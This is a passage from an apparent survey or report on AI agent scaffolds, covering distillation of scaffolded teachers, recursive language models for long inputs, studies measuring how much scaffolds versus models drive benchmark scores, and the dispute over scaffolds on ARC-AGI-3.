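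The theorem also covers graphs of every size at once. A sufficiently deep model can handle all graphs up to a certain size, and a long enough chain of thought can carry out the search step by step. Looking up a table entry does not require a neural network, so the search program does all the difficult work in this example. The theorem shows that a loop with some memory can turn trivial steps into a harder computation, but it does not predict how much a scaffold will improve a strong model's performance on practical tasks.

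### Training a model to imitate its own scaffold

Perhaps a model could learn to do without a scaffold. Gai and colleagues recorded what scaffolded models, which they call teachers, did and trained other models, called students, on the records. The students then had to work without a scaffold.

The first experiments used tiny networks with about 0.68 million parameters. One task was Sokoban, a puzzle in which a player pushes a box onto a target, on a five-by-five grid. In one scaffold, a program kept a queue of positions and always continued from the most promising one, while the model narrowed the options to two moves at each position. This scaffolded model solved 99% of the ordinary puzzles and 98% of a set with longer solutions.

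Another scaffold used backtracking. After every move, a verifier estimated the model's chance of finishing correctly, and the more a move reduced that chance, the more likely the program was to undo it. If a move reduced the chance from 80% to 20%, the program would undo it three times out of four.

Students of the same size as the model in the teacher did not come close to it. Those that started from the original model stayed near its level without a scaffold, and those that learned from the records alone did worse. Using 20 times as many records barely helped, and longer training added only a few points. Three other changes did narrow the gap:

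- Larger students did better. With backtracking, the largest ones overtook the teacher. With the queue, the gap shrank from 65 percentage points to 13 but never closed.
- Simpler scaffolds were easier to imitate. In a task about matching brackets, the teacher just deleted the last four tokens after an error and tried again. A student of the same size reached 97%, against 99.6% for a teacher with a perfect verifier. When the mix of brackets was unfamiliar, the gap was wider, at 68% against 87%.
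- Students with a longer chain of thought could match the scaffold. On arithmetic problems with 20 operations, a model caught up once it wrote out at least 19 of the steps. The scaffold had unusual help in this test, because its verifier compared each step with the correct one.

The most realistic experiment used Qwen3-1.7B, an open model with 1.7 billion parameters, on 500 problems from mathematics competitions. In the largest version of the scaffold, the model wrote 64 separate solutions and merged them in groups of four, first into 16, then into four, then into a final answer. This took 85 calls and solved 43.6% of the problems, compared with about 31% for a single call. The student levelled off at about 36%. Adjusting more of its parameters during training added only 2.2 points, but a student with four billion parameters matched the scaffold.

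These results fit the theory but don't test it directly. Merging 64 attempts may help simply because it filters out random mistakes, and the researchers expect scaffolds to help for more than one reason. The four-billion-parameter model was probably better at mathematics to begin with. The researchers also switched off Qwen's thinking mode, so the same small model might have done better with a long chain of thought.

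QED-Nano, a four-billion-parameter model trained specifically to write Olympiad proofs, gained no clear advantage from the same kind of scaffold with five to seven calls. It did gain one with 40 calls, but the record of a typical run was then about 1.4 million tokens long. The model's context window holds 262,000 tokens, so a student could not have trained on the complete record.

### Working on text that does not fit

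A scaffold can let a model work with text too long for its context window by storing the text outside it. *Recursive Language Models* (Zhang, Kraska and Khattab, 2025) describes a scaffold that stores the user's text as a variable in a Python session. The model receives only basic information, such as the text's length and its first few words, and writes code to examine the rest. The scaffold runs the code and returns a shortened version of the printed output. The method is called "recursive" because the code can also call a model on any piece of the text.

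Suppose a file contains 5,000 questions from customers, and the task is to find the most common of six types. Keywords won't do, because customers express the same problem in many ways. The model could write this:

```
labels = []
for question in text.splitlines():
    labels.append(ask_model("Which of the six types is this? " + question))
answer = most_common(labels)
```

These four lines make 5,000 model calls, each with its own short context. A lead agent that starts subagents through separate tool calls would have to write 5,000 requests, and its context window would fill up. The code can also build an answer longer than the context window, since the answer is stored in a variable.

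Zhang and colleagues tested the idea on four benchmarks. CodeQA has multiple-choice questions about large codebases. Questions in this version of BrowseComp-Plus require facts from several documents in a set of 1,000. In OOLONG, the answer depends on almost every line of the text, and in OOLONG-Pairs it depends on almost every pair of lines. The results below are for GPT-5, with the cheaper GPT-5-mini handling the recursive calls. OpenCode is an ordinary coding agent.

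| Method | CodeQA | BrowseComp-Plus | OOLONG | OOLONG-Pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length of input in tokens | 23,000 to 4.2 million | 6 to 11 million | 131,000 | 32,000 |
| GPT-5 alone | 24.0 | 0.0 | 44.0 | 0.1 |
| Compaction | 58.0 | 70.5 | 46.0 | 0.1 |
| OpenCode, text in a file | 64.0 | 94.0 | 52.0 | 4.8 |
| Text in a variable, no recursive calls | 58.0 | 88.0 | 36.0 | 43.9 |
| One level of recursion | 62.0 | 91.3 | 56.0 | 58.0 |
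| Three levels of recursion | 58.0 | 92.0 | 58.0 | 76.0 |

For very long inputs, keeping the text outside the context window matters most. OpenCode, which kept the text in a file, scored slightly higher than the recursive model on BrowseComp-Plus. Recursion made the biggest difference on OOLONG-Pairs, where the input takes up only about an eighth of GPT-5's 272,000-token window. GPT-5 failed there because 1,000 lines form about half a million pairs, far too many to consider in one answer. A larger window would not have helped, and neither did compaction, because almost no line could safely be left out.

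The recursive model cost an average of $0.99 per question on BrowseComp-Plus, while reading all the documents would have cost $1.50 to $2.75 even with GPT-5-mini. Some runs cost much more than others, though. OOLONG-Pairs has only 20 questions, all of them artificial, and Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the method needs harder and more natural tests.

*Recursive Models for Long-Horizon Reasoning* (2026) proves that recursion can exponentially reduce the context a model needs. For example, a ten-move game with three options at each move has 59,049 possible endings. A model that examines one line of play at a time and keeps only the result of each finished branch needs to store just the current ten moves and a few results.

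More levels of recursion can make results worse. The open model Qwen3-Coder scored 66% on CodeQA with no recursive calls and 44% with three levels, because it often wrote faulty code and the faults spread to the calls below. *Think, But Don't Overthink* (2026) repeated the experiments with DeepSeek v3.2 and Kimi K2 and found that deeper recursion led to redundant calls, long waits and worse answers. Results also depend on what each call can do. In *Recursive Agent Harnesses*, Lumer and Paul (2026) let the code start complete agents with their own tools and files. With this setup, GPT-5 scored 81% on a version of OOLONG, compared with 72% in Codex.

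The model also has to find a sensible way to divide the problem. On LongCoT-Mini, a benchmark of long reasoning problems, a recursive scaffold raised GPT-5.2's overall score from 38.7% to 50.6%. Its chess score rose from 36.6% to 93%, but its mathematics score fell from 26% to 5.6%. When the researchers added hints about how to split the problems, the mathematics score rose to 32% and the overall score to 65.6%. Part of the scaffold's success therefore came from people who understood the structure of the tasks.

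### Are useful agents hybrids?

In each of these systems, a conventional program does work that the model did badly or could not do alone. Some researchers conclude that a language model is only one component of an intelligent system. The computer scientist Subbarao Kambhampati argues this in *Can Large Language Models Reason and Plan?* (2024). In his view, models are good at generating ideas but cannot guarantee that the ideas are right. They also cannot reliably check their own answers, because they approve wrong ones and reject correct ones.

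He and his colleagues proposed LLM-Modulo in *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks* (2024). The model suggests a plan, outside critics check it, and the model revises it until the critics find nothing wrong. For a holiday, one critic might add up the costs and another check that no two flights overlap. The model can also translate plans into a form the critics can process, and help users state what they want.

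*Robust Planning with Compound LLM Architectures* (2024) explains that if the critics are correct, the system will never accept a plan that breaks their rules. However, it will find a plan only if the model eventually suggests a good one. The guarantee also covers only what the critics check. A plan can satisfy every rule about costs and dates and still send a family with small children to a nightclub district, so someone has to decide what the critics should check.

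In *The biggest advance in AI since the LLM*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus made a similar argument about Claude Code after its source code leaked in 2026. He described a central file, with 3,167 lines and 486 branch points, as classical symbolic AI, which uses explicitly programmed rules. Marcus has advocated combining such rules with neural networks, an approach called neurosymbolic AI, for 25 years. He concluded that Claude Code is better because it combines the two, not because of scaling.

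Marcus is right that much of Claude Code is conventional software, but his conclusion about scaling doesn't follow. Auto-GPT also had a conventional loop, but it lacked a reliable model. The number of branch points doesn't measure how much the rules contribute, since almost any large program has hundreds of them. And if any software around a network makes a system neurosymbolic, then a chatbot is neurosymbolic because a program stores its transcript. Marcus does not regard hybrids as a complete solution. In *Even more good news for the future of neurosymbolic AI*, he discusses one that used far less energy than a language model but was built for a single purpose. He would prefer a general system that can work out what each task requires.

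The obvious reply to both arguments is that people need aids too. Hardly anyone can multiply two ten-digit numbers in their head, but most adults can do it on paper. Pilots use checklists, accountants record every transaction twice, and mathematicians ask colleagues to check their proofs. We still say that the pilot can fly and that the person with the paper did the multiplication. A model's need for memory, tools and checks is therefore weak evidence that it cannot reason.

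But people invented checklists and bookkeeping after noticing their own mistakes, and they usually decide for themselves when to use paper. In most of the systems above, engineers chose the search procedure, the critics and the hints. Recursive language models are a partial exception, because the model writes the code that divides the task. The comparison with people becomes stronger as a model can design and correct more of its own scaffold.

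### Limits that better models can and cannot remove

Language models have already overcome several supposed limits. In 2022 Fortnow wrote that machine learning seemed unable to learn to multiply large numbers, and that AI was far from filling in the details of his informal proofs. He now admits on the blog Computational Complexity that he had not imagined models would find the proofs themselves in less than five years.

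Limits on computation, working memory and reliability all ease as models get larger, reason for longer and make fewer errors. In *To Scaffold or Not to Scaffold*, Komesarook (2026) gives the example of a financial statement in which a figure on page 5 has to match one on page 800. Checking this with today's models can require several agents and careful coordination, but with a large enough context window, a single question about the whole document might be enough. He notes that a simple agent with a search tool could still be cheaper, and that its mistakes would be easier to trace. The limits also don't disappear entirely. Even a model that gets 99.9% of steps right will fail in half of all 693-step runs if nothing corrects its errors.

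Improving a model cannot give it facts that exist only outside it. Suppose a shop asks a model whether a customer's payment went through last night, and the prompt is the same whether or not it did. The model's answer depends only on its weights, the prompt and chance, so it is equally likely to say "yes" in both cases. If the payment was as likely to succeed as to fail, the model will be right half the time on average. A model a thousand times larger would do no better with the same prompt, but a very small one could answer correctly if it could check the bank account.

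Some facts don't exist until somebody acts. Komesarook mentions negotiations, where the other side has yet to respond, and experiments that show two versions of a website to different users. Long projects contain many decisions that depend on such facts. *The Tasteful Agent* (2026) tested models on choices between ways of continuing a task. Accuracy fell on average as the consequences got further away, and more reasoning did not help. Between the lowest and highest reasoning settings, the score of GPT-5.6 Sol changed by −0.2 points and that of GPT-5.6 Luna by +2.2. Both models reasoned longest about the group of decisions they got wrong most often, which suggests that the evidence they needed appeared only later in the work.

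A scaffold can sometimes get that evidence by trying both options in separate copies of the project and comparing the results. This works for code, which is easy to copy and restore, but not for an announcement to every customer, where someone has to choose before the evidence exists.

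## How much of an agent's performance comes from its scaffold?

Without a scaffold, a model could not open a file or run a command, so it would score close to zero on most of the benchmarks in this section. Researchers therefore usually ask how much results change when the same model moves from one working scaffold to another. Their answers seem to conflict. In some studies the scaffold matters more than the model, while in others it accounts for less than 1% of the variation in results.

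### Evidence for large effects

In *Just a Wrapper?*, Gundlach, Brown and colleagues (2026) analysed accuracy and cost data from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL) for 18 models on benchmarks of programming, web browsing and scientific work. Most benchmarks have their own scaffold, and HAL also runs a general one. On CORE-Bench Hard, changing the scaffold let some models reach the same accuracy at about a hundredth of the cost. The researchers estimate that the price of a given level of performance falls about tenfold a year, so a hundredfold saving is equivalent to roughly two years of progress.

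They also compared how much models and scaffolds contribute to the variation in accuracy. A statistical model that knew only the benchmark and the cost of each run explained about 52% of the variance. Adding the scaffold's name improved the fit more than adding the model's name. The comparison holds cost constant, so it favors scaffolds that reach a given score cheaply. It is also shaky because most of the scaffolds ran on only one benchmark, which makes it hard to tell a good scaffold from an easy benchmark. The variance analysis in *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) has the same weakness. Its estimate of the scaffold effect was among the least stable when the researchers removed one combination of benchmark and scaffold at a time.

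*Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) collects more cases in which the model stayed the same and the scaffold changed. All the models below except GPT-5.4 date from 2025.

| Model | Benchmark | Change of scaffold | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | SWE-bench Pro | Standard scaffold (SEAL) to Claude Code | 45.9% to 55.4% |
| Grok 4 | SWE-bench Verified | SWE-agent to xAI's own scaffold | 58.6% to 72–75% |
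| GPT-5.4 | Terminal-Bench 2 | Before and after automatic improvement | 69.7% to 77.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | SWE-bench Verified Mini | HAL's general scaffold to SWE-agent | 34% to 68% |
| GPT-5 | SWE-bench Verified Mini | HAL's general scaffold to SWE-agent | 12% to 46% |

With SEAL, the six leading models on SWE-bench Pro scored between 41.0% and 45.9%, a range of 4.9 percentage points. Claude Opus 4.5 gained about twice that from the change of scaffold. But different teams produced the scores in the table with different scaffolds and budgets, so we can't tell from the table which parts of a scaffold made the difference.

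In a more controlled test, Zhang, Xu and colleagues ran three models on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, twice with each of three scaffolds. The minimal scaffold did not shorten the history, retry failed tool calls or check results. The improved one shortened the history and retried failed calls, and the full one also checked every step and could return to an earlier state.

| Model | Minimal | Improved | Full |
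|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.1 | 52.5% | 56.5% | 65.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 55.0% | 58.5% | 63.5% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 52.0% | 59.0% | 60.5% |

The variance between scaffolds was 7.8 times the variance between models (18.48 against 2.37). The best model also changed with each scaffold. These changes in rank are weak evidence, since Kimi's lead over GPT-5.4 with the improved scaffold was only one attempt out of 200. The rise in scores from the minimal to the full scaffold is more convincing, because all three models improved by at least 8.5 points.

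### Evidence for small effects

METR, which evaluates AI systems, measures a model's time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, that the model completes about half the time. Critics suspected that METR's simple scaffolds held the models back, so in February 2026 a METR researcher tested Claude Opus 4.5 in Claude Code and GPT-5 in Codex. The researcher compared the results with METR's existing ones for Opus 4.5 in a simple ReAct loop and GPT-5 in Triframe, a scaffold in which some model calls propose actions and others rate them.

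Neither commercial product clearly beat the scaffold it was compared with. When the researcher repeatedly resampled the results to estimate the uncertainty, Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of the samples and Codex beat Triframe in 14.5%. Giving Claude Code four times as many tokens barely changed its result. Earlier checks on other models had not found major improvements either.

People usually use Claude Code and Codex interactively and check the work as it proceeds, but in METR's tests the agents worked alone. GPT-5 in Codex sometimes ended with an offer, such as to save the changes, when there was no user to accept it. The results therefore don't show how much these scaffolds help a person who works with the agent.

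The smallest published figure comes from Dan, Da and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, a repaired version of the benchmark on which Opus 4.5 gained 9.5 points. They ran three open models with three scaffolds on all 642 tasks. The scaffold mini-SWE-agent offers only a command line, while Pi and OpenCode add tools for reading, searching and editing files.

| Model | mini-SWE-agent | Pi | OpenCode |
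|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | 95.6% | 96.6% | 96.4% |
| Kimi K3 | 97.5% | 96.0% | 97.7% |
| Inkling | 89.9% | 84.1% | 91.6% |

The task accounted for 31.7% of the variance in whether an attempt succeeded, the model for 2.65%, the scaffold for 0.29% and the pairing of model and scaffold for 0.36%. The remaining 65% was unexplained variation between attempts at the same task.

### What a share of variance means

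The 0.29% is a share of the variance in individual attempts, each of which either succeeds or fails, and even a valuable scaffold explains little of that variance. Suppose one scaffold solves 50% of the tasks and another solves 60%. The average is 55%, so the variance of individual outcomes is 0.55 × 0.45 = 0.2475. Each scaffold is five points from the average, which contributes 0.05² = 0.0025, or about 1% of the total, though most developers would be glad of the extra ten points.

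The model's share of 2.65% is equally misleading. Averaged over the scaffolds, Kimi K3 solved 97.1% of the tasks and Inkling 88.5%, so Inkling failed almost four times as often.

Leaderboards compare average scores, which don't include the variation between tasks. If we leave out the task and the unexplained variation, the remaining 3.3% comes from the model, the scaffold and their pairing. The model then accounts for about 80% of the differences between average scores, the scaffold for 9% and the pairing for 11%. Scaffolds still explain only about a ninth as much as models here, but the original percentages made both look trivial.

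Near-perfect scores also leave little room for improvement. On a subset of 51 hard tasks, Inkling solved 21 with Pi and 32 with OpenCode, a difference of 22 percentage points.

### How an average of zero can hide a 20-point change

Suppose two models each score 70 with one scaffold and 50 with the other, but with opposite preferences:

| | Scaffold 1 | Scaffold 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 70 | 50 | 60 |
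| Model B | 50 | 70 | 60 |
| Average | 60 | 60 | 60 |

The average scaffold effect and the average model effect are both zero, yet changing the scaffold moves each model's score by 20 points. All the variation comes from model-scaffold interaction, the part of a score that depends on the pairing and cannot be predicted from the model's and scaffold's average scores. For model A with scaffold 1, the prediction from the averages is 60 + 60 − 60 = 60. The actual score is 70, so the interaction is +10.

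If model B had instead scored 50 and 30, there would be no interaction, since scaffold 1 would raise both models' scores by 20 points. A company could then choose the best model and the best scaffold separately. In the original example, it has to test each model with each scaffold, because using one scaffold for both models gives an average of 60, while matching each model to the right scaffold gives 70.

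Real agents can differ this much. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Finding the Right Fit*, tested 66 combinations of model, scaffold and benchmark. These are the results for two models on 63 tasks from Terminal-Bench 4:

| Scaffold | Claude Opus 5 | GPT-6 Astra | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenHands | 57.1% | 49.2% | 53.2% |
| openJiuwen | 41.3% | 54.0% | 47.6% |
| Pi | 30.2% | 60.3% | 45.2% |
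| DeepSeek Harness | 34.9% | 52.4% | 43.7% |

Moving from OpenHands to Pi lowers the average by only eight points, but Claude loses 27 and GPT gains 11. Claude leads GPT by 7.94 points in OpenHands and trails it by 30.16 in Pi. Each combination ran only once, so Claude's five-task lead in OpenHands could be luck, but its 19-task deficit in Pi is much harder to explain that way.

The run records show a possible cause of such differences. In one task, Kimi K3 started an image editor in a way that left it waiting indefinitely for input. Pi sets no time limit on commands by default, so the model received no further output and the run ended after 40 minutes. In openJiuwen, the same mistake produced a timeout message after five minutes. Kimi diagnosed the problem, found that the program had already written the image, and passed the test. GPT-6 Astra was less exposed to this weakness because it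 set its own time limits on more than half its commands in Pi.

Kimi had a different problem in OpenHands, which stops a run when the model repeats the same failed action. In 48 of the 55 runs it stopped, Kimi had repeatedly sent an edit request without the required text. Kimi avoided this error in openJiuwen, which has separate tools for writing and editing. Kimi's scores on all three benchmarks were highest with openJiuwen, by 5.6 to 11.1 points. However, Li and colleagues assembled that scaffold themselves from a general framework, and on two of the benchmarks it also showed the model how much time was left.

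### Do stronger models depend less on the scaffold?

*Harness-Bench* (Yao, Tan and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models in seven scaffolds on 274 general work tasks, such as updating records and preparing reports. The best and worst scaffolds were 5.0 to 9.5 points apart for nine of the models. The gap was 39.2 points for the tenth, the small open model Qwen3.8-27B. Models with higher average scores tended to vary less between scaffolds (a rank correlation of −0.76, or −0.67 without Qwen).

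Qwen scored 25.9% in Goose, its worst scaffold, and 65.1% in OpenCode. Goose has no tool for reading text files, so a model has to read them through the command line. Other models did this, but in the runs the researchers inspected, Qwen called nonexistent tools 69 times, nearly always to read a file. A stronger model can often work around an awkward scaffold, but a weaker one may need a scaffold that fits how it usually works.

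This is only a tendency. Claude Opus 5 was one of the strongest models in Li and colleagues' study, but its score still varied by 27 points between scaffolds. The size of the effect also depends on how success is measured. Harness-Bench gives partial credit for each finished part of a task, and on that measure GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest average score and varied little between scaffolds. However, the share of tasks it completed in full ranged from 23% to 32%.

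Yao, Tan and colleagues also tested whether matching scaffolds to models improves performance. They used some of the tasks to choose the best scaffold for each model, then tested that choice on the rest. Compared with using one scaffold for all models, this raised the share of fully completed tasks by about 2.6 percentage points but barely changed the average score. Much of the best pairing's apparent advantage on a benchmark may therefore not carry over to new tasks, even similar ones.

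In office work without coding, scaffolds again make little difference on average but a large difference in some cases. *MultiVerse* (Yang, Gun and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models on 396 tasks that involved simulated versions of services such as Gmail and Slack. It compared a bare loop with four scaffolds that people use in practice, and ran everything three times. On average, the four scaffolds scored 0.05 points below the bare loop. But on tasks that required asking the user for missing information, OpenHands raised Claude Sonnet 5's score by 10.3 points and lowered Claude Opus 4.6's by 10.7. Both effects appeared in all three runs.

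These exceptions rarely changed which model was better overall. Yang and colleagues compared every pair of models in the bare loop and in each of the other scaffolds. The order stayed the same in 251 of 264 comparisons, so someone choosing a model for general office work could mostly rely on a ranking from another scaffold.

### How much belongs to the model?

In *Model or Scaffold?*, Bulut (2026) separated the effects of models, scaffolds and their pairings on two public leaderboards. He estimated each agent's ability from the tasks it solved, adjusting for their difficulty. The table adds two studies discussed above, with shares calculated from their published results. The last two rows use success rates instead of estimated ability, so the comparison is approximate.

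| Results | Model | Scaffold | Pairing |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, all 166 runs | 53% | 38% | 9% |
| SWE-bench Verified, 35 overlapping runs | 81% | 14% | 5% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0, all 143 runs | 88% | 8% | 4% |
| Dan and colleagues, nine combinations | 80% | 9% | 11% |
| Zhang, Xu and colleagues, nine combinations | 3% | 88% | 9% |

The first row is unreliable because 93 of the 111 models appear in only one scaffold. If a team tests a new model only in its own new scaffold, a high score could be due to the model or the scaffold. The second row covers only runs where every model appears with at least two scaffolds and every scaffold with at least two models. It is more reliable, but it has so little data that the scaffold's share could be anywhere from 2% to 39%. Terminal-Bench 2.0 has much more overlap between models and scaffolds, and gives a range of 4% to 14%.

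Bulut then tried to predict the scores of new model-scaffold pairings from separate results for the model and the scaffold. The predictions were off by 4.1 points on Terminal-Bench and 7.4 on SWE-bench. On SWE-bench, averaging the model's other scores worked just as well (off by 7.2 points), so information about the scaffold did not improve the prediction.

Teams choose their own models and scaffolds, so the leaderboards do not prove what caused the differences in performance. The share attributed to the pairing of model and scaffold also includes luck and differences between versions of the same scaffold. Even so, in three of the four more reliable rows, the model accounts for about 80% to 90% of the differences.

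The last row differs mainly because Zhang, Xu and colleagues deliberately chose models of similar ability. Including a weaker model would change the result. If we lower all three of Kimi's scores by 20 points, the variance between scaffolds remains 18.48, since each model still gains as much as before, but the variance between models rises from 2.37 to about 104. The ratio of scaffold variance to model variance therefore falls from 7.8 to about 0.18, even though the scaffolds are just as useful.

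A company choosing among three leading models with similar scores may gain more by improving its scaffold than by switching models, but one considering a much cheaper and weaker model should expect the model to matter more.

### Real differences, luck and faulty connections

An agent can get different results when it runs the same task twice. Liu and Han (2026), in *What Does a Harness Buy?*, therefore compared the effect of changing the scaffold with the effect of rerunning the same agent. They ran seven models, including Claude Opus 5.5, in Claude Code, mini-SWE-agent and OpenCode on SWE-bench Verified. On the 45 hardest tasks, changing the scaffold typically altered the outcome of 13% of the tasks, the same share as rerunning the agent.

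They also ran four of the models on a larger set of 447 tasks, which allows more precise comparisons between scaffolds. In eight of the twelve pairwise comparisons, they could rule out a gap of more than five points. Claude Code and mini-SWE-agent differed by an average of only 0.2 points, even though Claude Code is a full commercial product and mini-SWE-agent gives the model little more than a command line.

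There were exceptions here too. OpenCode was 8 to 9 points worse than the other two with Qwen3.8-27B on the larger set, but 14 points better than mini-SWE-agent with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash on the hard tasks. The second result is less certain. Liu and Han calculate that an experiment with 45 tasks would detect a true difference of about a dozen points only half the time.

Qwen's poor result in OpenCode is surprising, because OpenCode was its best scaffold in Harness-Bench. The tasks were different, but the limit on reply length may also have mattered. Liu and Han found that many of Qwen's replies hit the limit and that OpenCode did not let the model continue, whereas Yao, Tan and colleagues had set the limit to the maximum each model supports. A result that seems to show how well a model and a scaffold work together may therefore depend on a single configuration setting.

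The connection between a scaffold and a benchmark can have an even larger effect. Liu and Han cite an experiment by Zheng and colleagues in which one scaffold scored 19.1% with a minimal connection to the benchmark and 73.4% with a complete one. Anyone who tested it only with the minimal connection would have concluded that the scaffold was very poor.

### Baselines, tasks and specialised scaffolds

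HAL and METR both tested GPT-5, a model from 2025, so newer models cannot explain why their results conflict. On HAL, GPT-5 scored 34 points higher in SWE-agent than in the general scaffold, but METR found no clear difference between Codex and Triframe. The baseline more likely explains the conflict, though the tasks also differed. HAL's general scaffold makes the model write Python code for every action, whereas SWE-agent was designed for repairing software. METR compared scaffolds that were all reasonably suited to its tasks. Gundlach and colleagues acknowledge that their results are relative to HAL's scaffold, and that many other scaffolds would look amazing next to a baseline without tools.

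A scaffold that suits one kind of work may not suit another. For four of the five models that Li and colleagues tested, the best scaffold changed from one benchmark to the next. Kimi K3's scores in Harness-Bench ranged from 60.0% to 69.5% on the general tasks, but from 28.1% to 72.7% on tasks with images or other media. The second range is based on only 26 tasks, so some of it is probably due to chance.

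Some scaffolds do well because their designers tuned them to a particular benchmark. Gundlach and colleagues warn that the specialised scaffolds on HAL may work less well elsewhere. They also suspect that companies gain an advantage by training models inside their own products. On CORE-Bench Hard, Claude models did exceptionally well in Claude Code. But Li and colleagues found that Claude did better in OpenHands than in Claude Code on one of their three benchmarks, and that Codex was never the best scaffold for GPT-6 Astra.

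In an extreme case, a scaffold handles so much of the task that the model barely affects the score. ComtradeBench tests whether an agent can collect records from an unreliable data service. Its original scaffold retried failed requests, removed duplicates and submitted the results by itself. Claude and Kimi both scored 97.5 out of 100, and a script without any model scored 96.8. In *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks*, Zhang, Motaali and colleagues (2026) gave these jobs to the model and replaced the scoring program, which had checked the form of the answer but not whether the records were correct. On a scale from 0 to 1, eight models then ranged from 0.974 for Claude Fable 5 to zero for two older open models. Both changes were necessary to reveal the difference.

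### Cost varies more than accuracy

Two scaffolds with similar scores can use very different amounts of computation. *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* (Vats and Golev, 2026) reports tests of Qwen 3.6 Plus and MiniMax M2.5 in three scaffolds on 50 command-line tasks. For the same model, success rates differed by at most eight points between scaffolds. With Qwen, the OpenCode scaffold used 1.15 million tokens per solved task, about 40 times as many as the 28,000 used by the Goose scaffold. The ratio was similar with MiniMax.

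The true gap is probably smaller. Qwen solved 48% of the tasks in Goose and took about 18 turns per task, so Goose's figure comes to only about 750 tokens per turn. This is implausibly low for a scaffold that resends its instructions and history with every call. Vats and Golev note that the scaffolds report tokens differently, and Goose's count may omit much of the repeated input. Token counts also exaggerate differences in price, because stored text costs less.

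Studies that calculate prices find smaller but still important gaps. Liu and Han found that the most expensive scaffold cost less than 10% more than the cheapest for some models, but three to four times as much for another. In Harness-Bench, GPT-5.6 Sol cost about three times as much in Nanobot as in OpenClaw and fully completed fewer tasks. On Terminal-Bench 4, GPT-6 Astra solved 60.3% of the tasks in Pi at $4.66 each, and 52.4% in DeepSeek Harness at $19.94 each. It made more than four times as many model calls in DeepSeek Harness.

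The most economical scaffold also depends on the model. On SWE-Bench Pro V2, Kimi K3 used half as many tokens per solved task in Pi as in mini-SWE-agent, while GLM-5.3 used about the same number in all three scaffolds. On Terminal-Bench 4, Pi was economical for GPT-6 Astra but cost $20.28 per task with Claude Opus 5, which solved half as many tasks.

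## Whose intelligence does a scaffolded test score measure?

A high score can reflect the work of the people who built the scaffold. On ComtradeBench, a script with no model scored 96.8 out of 100. The best-documented dispute concerns ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of small, unfamiliar video games. ARC Prize, the nonprofit that runs it, at first barred scaffolds from its official leaderboard because it wanted to measure models rather than engineers. By September 2026 it was publishing two scores for the same model, 62.7% and 99.9%, from two scaffolds of its own.

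### How ARC-AGI-3 works

In each game, the player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and can press a few keys, undo a move or click a cell. The player gets no instructions and has to work out what the controls do and what counts as winning. *Can LLMs Improve Their Own Harness?* (Lehmann and Vahdati, 2026) describes a game called FT09, in which small patterned tiles show which surrounding tiles should match a reference colour and which should differ from it. Clicking a tile changes its colour, and in later levels one click can change several tiles at once. ARC Prize accepted a game only if at least two of ten ordinary people completed every level on their first attempt.

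The score depends on how few moves an agent needs. The foundation's paper, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), gives this formula for each level that the agent completes, apart from a small bonus for beating the human figure:

```
level score = (human moves / agent's moves)²
```

The human figure is roughly the median among test players who finished the level. If that figure is 10 moves, an agent that takes 20 scores 25%, and one that takes 100 scores 1%. Later levels count for more. In a five-level game, the weights rise from 1/15 to 5/15, so an agent that matches the human figure on the first three levels and then gets stuck scores 6/15, or 40%. The final score is the average over all games. Most people score well below 100%, since OpenAI estimates that the average tester would get about 48%.

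Only moves in the game count towards the score. Between moves, an agent can reason at length, run code or search through thousands of possibilities without losing points, if its scaffold allows it.

Anyone can play and study the 25 public games. Another 55 are semi-private, which means ARC Prize keeps them secret but has to send them to AI companies' servers to test the companies' models. The last 55 are fully private and are used in a competition. Scores from different sets are not directly comparable. The paper describes the public games as easier than the others, while ARC Prize's *Official Testing Policy* now describes them as harder than the semi-private ones.

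### Why ARC Prize barred scaffolds

ARC Prize wanted to measure how well a model handles a problem that nobody has prepared it for. A scaffold can defeat this purpose if its builders know the games, or know the general type of game and include strategies for it. According to the paper, the benchmark should measure the model's own general intelligence, not the ingenuity of people who build a system specially for the test. To demonstrate the problem, ARC Prize built a "Human Intelligence Harness" containing as much human knowledge as possible. It scores 95.3% on the public games (ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard*). Without such help, the leading models of March 2026 scored below 1% on the semi-private games.

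François Chollet, who designed the benchmark, argued that ordinary people can play the games without special preparation, so a generally intelligent system should be able to as well.

The foundation also had evidence from a test. It hired researchers to build general scaffolds around three public games, then ran the scaffolds on the full public set, which the researchers had not had access to. With a scaffold from Duke University, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on a variant of a game called TR87 and 0% on another game, BP35. Without the scaffold, it scored 0% on both. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* described TR87 as a known environment. ARC Prize concluded that the performance of specially engineered scaffolds on games their builders have seen does not carry over to new ones.

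But according to the paper, neither TR87 nor BP35 was among the three games the researchers had worked with. The scaffold worked on TR87 and failed on BP35, so it did transfer to new games, though unevenly. The Duke scaffold let the model write Python code to search and process the record of its own moves, but it did not contain a solution to TR87. Opus 4.6 may therefore have been able to work out TR87 all along, if it could consult its earlier moves.

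### What the official scaffold threw away

The official tests had a scaffold too, although the paper describes them as using none. Some program had to run the loop between the model and the game, and this one kept the grids and visible replies but discarded the model's private reasoning. Once the history exceeded 175,000 characters, the program dropped the oldest part.

ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* traces the models' low scores to faults in their thinking. For instance, the models noticed what a move did but failed to infer the general rule, or mistook the game for a different one from their training data. This analysis led OpenAI to examine the runs of its newer model, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (July 2026) blames much of the model's confusion on the scaffold. After every move, the model had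 to work out the game again from the remaining history, without the plans and insights behind its earlier moves.

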